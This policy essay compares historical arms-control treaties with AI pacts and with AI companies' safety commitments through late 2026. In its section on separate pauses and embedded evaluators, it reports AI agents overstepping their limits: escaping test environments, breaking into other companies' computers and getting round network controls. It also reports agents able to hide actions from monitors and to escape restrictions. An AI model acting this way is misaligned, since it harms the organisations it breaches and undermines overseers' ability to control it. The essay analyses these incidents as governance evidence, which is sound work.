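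The Washington treaty had no inspectors. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call it the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, though the US Navy claimed that another clause allowed the excess. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each about 20% heavier than announced. The British discovered the Italian breach by accident in 1936, when the ship needed repairs at Gibraltar, and the United States missed most of Japan's breaches.

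Downs and colleagues also list the giant Japanese battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in November 1937, after the limits had expired. Japan's naval staff had ordered the first designs in 1934. Designing the ship broke no rule and gave Japan a head start when the treaty ended.

In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan's navy minister accepted a limit of three battleships for every five American ones because he thought Japan could not win a building race against the much richer United States. Many of his officers disagreed, and they gained influence over the next decade. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. The treaty had saved its members a great deal of money and ended a naval race between Britain and the United States, but it didn't prevent the Pacific War. Without it, the United States could have built a much larger lead over Japan,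 which might have deterred Japan or brought war sooner.

### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then enlarged the weapons programme it had promised to end. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees, did much of the work, which included preparing anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior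 scientists defected to Britain in 1989.

The ban on germ weapons gives critics of pacts their best evidence that an agreement can increase danger by disarming the honest side. Suppose two rivals each have a germ weapons programme that adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If only one rival keeps the ban, its two points disappear, and the world is worse off only if the other programme becomes more than twice as dangerous. That could happen because the cheat expands it or because the honest side stops preparing for an attack. The Soviet Union did expand its programme, and Western governments would probably have spent more on defences if they had known.

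President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so the convention did not cause American disarmament. The United States could also still threaten nuclear retaliation. A country that halted frontier AI development might be more exposed, because its best defence against a rival's secret system could be the kind of system it had agreed not to build.

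### Missiles and warheads

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the SALT I talks because it feared espionage. The two sides relied on satellites instead. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so the interim agreement of 1972 limited launchers.

Limiting launchers but not warheads left a dangerous gap. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be almost sure of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys about 50 enemy missiles and has none left. If each missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy almost all 100 with 20 missiles and keep the other 80. Both sides have the same number of launchers in each case, but striking first gives an advantage only in the second.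 During the 1970s both countries fitted many of their missiles with several warheads.

START I, signed in 1991, cut launchers and bombers by about 30% and warheads by about 40%. The two governments told each other where their weapons were, and inspectors counted and measured them to check. Under START I each type of missile counted as carrying a set number of warheads. Under its successor, New START, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles, while the host country kept soft covers over the warheads to hide their design. But each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

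Inspectors visited only declared sites, between 10 and 28 times a year depending on the treaty. Satellites and spies had to find anything else. Baker points out that even a false declaration can help inspectors. A country that must report how many missiles it keeps at every base has to tell a much more detailed lie, which a visit to one base could expose.

The INF Treaty banned a class of missile, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 of them. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because a single flight test at a forbidden range is a breach. Each side could also post up to 30 monitors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left it.

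In the 2000s Russia began developing a missile that broke the treaty. The United States took about five years to accuse it, but Baker still tentatively judges American monitoring adequate. At the time of the accusation, Russia needed about two more years to finish testing, and five years later it had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. The United States could not persuade Russia to give them up, however, and its only remaining option was to leave the treaty. It did so in 2019, partly because China had never joined and was building such missiles freely. In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", Fred Iklé had foreseen the difficulty of responding to a violation once it is detected.

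According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Accounts differ on what replaced New START. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, published in Russia in October, the two countries have had no limits, tacit understandings or negotiations since the expiry. Russia had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but the United States did not want to limit itself while China enlarged its arsenal.

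Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that they promised further dialogue on nuclear risks but agreed no limits. China has more than 600 warheads and wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, to make large cuts first. In Business Standard's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first ever trilateral talks amid global tensions*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association suggests that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks. An AI pact between the United States and China could fail in the same way if a third country came close to catching up.

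### Why good compliance can mislead

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mostly kept their strategic arms treaties. Downs and colleagues explain that such a record may not show that rivals can keep a demanding agreement with little enforcement, because governments may sign only treaties they would find easy to keep. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by three quarters. She counts no more mistakes at its concerts than at those of a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her orchestras may now be playing easier music.

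The treaties that exist are not a fair sample of the treaties that governments might sign, so Downs and colleagues compare treaties by depth, meaning how far a treaty makes a state depart from what it would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties need more enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. A cut of about 37% needs the threat of permanent retaliation, and even that threat cannot sustain a deeper cut.

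SALT I required little restraint. It froze land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, which the United States never ratified, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Compliance with the Moscow Treaty of 2002 is even weaker evidence that arms limits restrain rivals. Baker reports that American intelligence agencies doubted they could verify the treaty by itself, but expected Russia to comply anyway because its weapons were so expensive to maintain.

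The INF Treaty and START I were deeper, and both sides complied with them for many years with little formal enforcement. That seems to count against Downs and colleagues, who reply that the Soviet collapse makes it hard to know how many weapons Moscow would have kept without the treaties. The same treaty can be shallow for one member and deep for another. The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that the United States had already renounced but the Soviet Union still wanted.

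If an AI company already planned to double its largest training run every year, and a pact allowed that, perfect compliance would not show whether the company would keep to a tighter limit. Companies could make their compliance more informative by giving outside evaluators their development plans before negotiating a limit.

A shallow treaty may still be worth having. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. Enemies can share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants. On this view, the number of weapons matters less than whether either side would gain by striking first or would have to decide in a hurry. In the example with 100 silos, an agreement to put only one warhead on each missile would remove the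 advantage of striking first, even if both sides built more missiles.

The INF Treaty reduced the second kind of pressure. American missiles in West Germany could have hit Soviet targets in about ten minutes, while missiles launched from the United States would have taken about half an hour. Removing the missiles in West Germany gave Soviet leaders more time to recognise a false alarm.

Schelling and Halperin's argument is compatible with the selection problem. An AI hotline, or advance notice of large training runs, could prevent a panic between governments and would require them to give up little. But keeping such an agreement for ten years would be poor evidence that they would comply with a halt.

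### Which lessons carry over to AI

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, considers rules on AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the main obstacles to checking such rules would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. Governments would have to reveal where their data centres are, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. He expects inspections to cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

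This depends on a way to check chips without revealing what they are computing, and the technology isn't ready. Baker notes that the most thorough systems for checking nuclear treaties have had no known major failures. But that record is limited, because the INF Treaty, START I and New START together produced only one allegation of serious secret cheating. A system that caught half of all attempts would have a 50% chance of catching a single one, and any attempts it missed might never become public.

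AI also changes much faster than missiles. Counting rules for missiles lasted ten years or more, but multiple warheads still soon undermined the limits in SALT I. Limits on training would need frequent revision, so members would have to let a standing body change them without a new treaty. When the IAEA strengthened its inspections in the 1990s, changes that needed only a majority vote took effect years sooner than those each country had to ratify.

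The governments that signed the missile treaties owned the missiles, whereas private companies own most frontier AI. The IAEA is a better precedent here because it inspects many privately owned nuclear plants. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection. The US government could likewise open American data centres to the same inspections it wanted in China.

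The civil value of AI is a harder problem. A government saves money when it scraps a missile, but a company that gives up a training run may lose customers. By Downs and colleagues' reasoning, an AI limit would therefore need stronger enforcement than most missile treaties had. They describe how such enforcement worked for oil tankers, whose crews had for decades discharged many times more oil at sea than the law allowed. After 1978, new rules required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a ship without them, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. A coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips could similarly require monitoring devices in data centres and refuse new chips to any owner without them.

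Members would also struggle to measure the danger itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can confirm. Researchers have no comparable way to show in advance that an AI system will do harm. Inspectors can count chips, but chips are only a rough guide to capability, as launchers were to warheads. A pact that counts chips therefore also needs embedded evaluators to notice when the count no longer reflects the danger.

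A ban on algorithm research would come closest to repeating the Biological Weapons Convention, because compliance would be so hard to verify. Members would be safer if they limited only the activities they can inspect and kept studying and defending against the rest.

The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker recommends starting AI inspections with an incomplete system and expanding its powers when governments become willing. The Soviet Union took 15 years to go from refusing inspectors in SALT I to accepting American monitors outside a missile factory. AI developers may not have that long, so rival governments would do well to start inspecting a few of each other's data centres before they agree on any limit.

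## How existing AI commitments have held

AI companies have promised restraint since at least 2018, mostly without the inspectors that the strategic arms treaties eventually had. Several of those promises have now come under commercial pressure, so we can compare what the companies wrote with what they did.

### Promises that companies interpret for themselves

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. The charter's example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI judges both the rival's chances and its carefulness, and nobody outside checks. It has kept competing with Anthropic, although the two are often only months apart. That is not necessarily a breach, since OpenAI could say that no rival has yet had a better-than-even chance. But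 the promise has had no visible effect on the danger.

In May 2024, 16 companies made a broader promise at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to define a level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model it couldn't keep below that level. They also promised to publish their methods by the next summit, in February 2025. Most of the leading American companies did so, though xAI published only a draft. No government inspects compliance, and because each company sets its own threshold, it can keep the promise by setting a high one.

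In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) calls promises of this kind if-then commitments, which require a developer to have certain safeguards if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. He accepts that they are often vague and explicitly preliminary, but defends them because mature research on AI risk could take decades. He suggests judging companies partly by how often they revise their frameworks. However, a company under pressure can also revise a framework to weaken it.

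Studies of compliance depend heavily on what companies disclose. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving the American and British safety institutes and several private evaluators early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight earlier promises to the White House. The average was 53%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the result is better evidence of how little outsiders can confirm than of how safe the companies are.

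In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has since said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead it would need to pause. It is least likely to have that lead in a close race, when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution.

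OpenAI's safety framework has contained a related clause since 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and judges that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. This resembles the threat to resume racing that holds a pact together in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But that threat deters a breach because both firms have already agreed to pace themselves, whereas OpenAI's clause lets it match a rival's weaker safeguards without obliging it to match stronger ones.

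### Pooled safety work

AI companies have found it easier to share safety work than to limit their own development. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop common safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. xAI and the Chinese laboratories had not joined. The exchanges are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a warning from one member has ever prevented an accident at another.

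In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Anthropic used long simulated conversations about high-stakes situations, which can reveal behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing tends to miss. It argued that companies should discuss such tests with one another because no single team can think of all the useful ones.

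The two companies published their findings, including unflattering ones. But the models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a release, and neither company had to give the other access to its offices or training records. Google, Meta and xAI did not take part. The exercise shows that direct competitors can test each other's products, but not whether either would accept a rival's judgment of a model it had not yet sold.

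Project Glasswing came closer to restraint. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios reported. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes the consortium that Anthropic then formed, whose members use the model to look for flaws in critical infrastructure and share what they learn. Each flaw they repair makes attacks harder no matter who builds the next such model, so the case that this project lowered the danger is stronger than it is for most such efforts. But companies outside the consortium had no access to the model and had to wait for others to find their weaknesses. AI Central also points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it.

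### Separate pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face and at least one other company. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause some of its training. In August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused more training after another agent got round its network controls, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the release of a model that did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

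Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations in August and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, after its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Two competitors were then holding back at about the same time, but each had just had an accident of its own, and neither described its pause as a response to the other's or as conditional on it.

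The companies' restraint that summer was still costly, and it seems to have come more from decisions made in a crisis than from any earlier promise. Only six months earlier, Anthropic had deleted its general promise to pause. Anyone relying on the companies' published policies would have expected less restraint than they showed.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began discussing safety work and an industry standards body, according to Business Today. Altman reportedly told staff that the companies would have to create the body without relying on the US government to lead. The article mentions no agreed rules. A standards body could turn separate pauses into coordinated restraint, but limiting the pace of development would raise the antitrust problems described earlier.

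### Evaluators inside the companies

The commitment on embedded evaluators is the clearest case of one company matching another's promise. On 12 September, the day Amodei made Anthropic's commitment public, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Each company's progress in carrying out the commitment is a fair measure of the value of such matching.

Outside testing was weak to begin with. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026). Companies had also tended to bring in testers shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Tests of a finished model also reveal little about whether the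 company monitors everywhere it runs the model internally.

A first trial inside OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, produced the best evidence so far that evaluators can reduce the danger. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. They also found a possible way for its coding agents to escape their restrictions and use all of a user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not reveal where it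 had done so.

Negotiations over the next stage were difficult. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publicly dispute redactions that Anthropic requires, but may not reveal the redacted text.

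OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the arrangements.

| Host | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Biological and chemical chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
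| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Four months, with agreed models and claims |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then a test of the monitors | First phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

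Apollo's six researchers get a good deal of access at OpenAI, including code, datasets, training results and the ability to question half-trained versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to, and they cannot publish what an employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential, and the right does make it harder for OpenAI to stay silent. But it would not help much if OpenAI had not selected the employee who knew of a problem.

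Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model earns its reward without doing the intended task). The review is narrower than monitoring the company itself, and short enough that OpenAI will know roughly when it is not being observed.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he observes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. In a later post, he writes that neither company has delivered the full promise, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Arms control involves the same trade-off between transparency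 and security, though here the two sides are on fairly good terms.

Both companies also choose who examines them. An evaluator has some reason to be lenient if it hopes for a second contract, and more reason if the company might buy it. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Having a regulator or an industry body assign the evaluators would remove much of this conflict of interest, but it would also lose the friendly cooperation that the pilots have depended on.

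### A delay that rivals did not match

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which reported a costlier step. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says Anthropic did this to improve security and alignment, not in response to an incident. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

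Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". It is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. He thinks American companies usually lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. The gain in safety is harder to estimate. If researchers removed 8% of the remaining danger each month, as in Gan's model, a six-week wait would lower a 30% risk to about 27%, and only for the systems of the company that waited.

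Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's plan. Google may have tested them carefully, and there is no evidence that it sped up because Anthropic had slowed down. But it had no agreement with Anthropic, and its customers got newer models while Anthropic's waited. Sceptics could add that companies often miss their own deadlines and can present an ordinary delay as a sacrifice. METR's staff at Anthropic could find out whether that happened here.

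Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not work on future models, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait. He compares the rule to a control rod in a reactor. The next table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each generation had to help build the next and nobody could start on a successor during the wait.

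| Days needed to build a successor | No waiting period | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

The rule slows developers little while a new model takes half a year to build, and would matter most if AI began to build its successors in days. A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, however fast the work became. Staff and older models would keep working during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller. The exemption for safety work is another weakness, since some alignment research also makes models more capable. In Gan's simulation of two countries, a rule that made one country's researchers use older models raised the global risk if the other country kept racing.

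Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block unsafe models and set safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei would let states pass stricter rules and would keep companies liable for harm even when they had complied. He rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he names no test result that would trigger this and nobody outside Anthropic who would decide.

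Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, criticized the proposal because he thinks slowing down isn't enough. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says nothing about keeping regulators honest. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He points out that Anthropic already files one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

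### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord of 29 September, which has no penalties. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its four pilots. The article also notes that the announcement came as California sued OpenAI over a long series of incidents.

It is hard to credit the accord with much so far, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to admit evaluators more than two weeks before they signed it. Altman's earlier pledge for OpenAI was also stronger than the accord, so if OpenAI now measures itself against the accord, it has a way to retreat from that pledge. The accord's effect would be easier to see if Google, Meta or SpaceXAI admitted evaluators on METR's terms after signing.

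### Washington and Beijing

Four days before the accord, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the channel had no start date, and that the two sides had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

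The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more ambitious. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he wanted to discuss how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control, and how to keep cyber and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. In a speech on 10 November, he said both sides expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

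Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. President Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither statement provides for inspection, which would be hard anyway because a software change could remove the human from the decision.

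BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a wider agreement on AI safety. The Straits Times, Rediff and Chinese state media mention no such guardrails, so it would be unwise to rely on that claim. None of these accounts describes a shared test, a limit on development or a working incident channel. Meanwhile, the United States had tightened its controls on 16 November by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

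China's stated view of pacing varies by speaker, but the positions are compatible. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The foreign ministry supports the dialogue and wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. State media have been harsher about Amodei's plan. In a passage quoted by Alberto, who blogs about AI, Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Beijing accepts safety talks in which it is an equal, but rejects a slowdown designed by American companies and accompanied by a chip embargo. It has not said what limits it would accept on its own laboratories.

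### Restraint without reciprocity

So far, companies have shared information and tests when they had to give up little to do so, and have loosened or narrowed promises that required more sacrifice. They sacrificed the most when each decided alone to hold back. This record is better than critics of voluntary promises might have expected, but it is weak support for a pact, whose members must hold back because the others do.

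Two companies that pause in the same month may appear to be cooperating when they are only reacting to the same events. Suppose a serious incident occurs in half of all months, and each company pauses with 80% probability in those months and 10% in the others, regardless of what the other does. The second company would then pause 72% of the time when the first does, and only 23% of the time when it doesn't.

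Better evidence would come from a company that had fixed its own faults, could profit by resuming, and kept waiting because a competitor was still waiting. No frontier company is publicly known to have done this. The embedded evaluators come closest, but OpenAI's matching promise required a smaller sacrifice than a pause, and OpenAI has kept only part of it. Anthropic's decision in January could add some evidence. If another company had by then delayed a model of its own, and evaluators at both could confirm the delays and the reasons for them, outsiders could begin to tell whether the companies were responding to each other or had delayed at the same time by coincidence.
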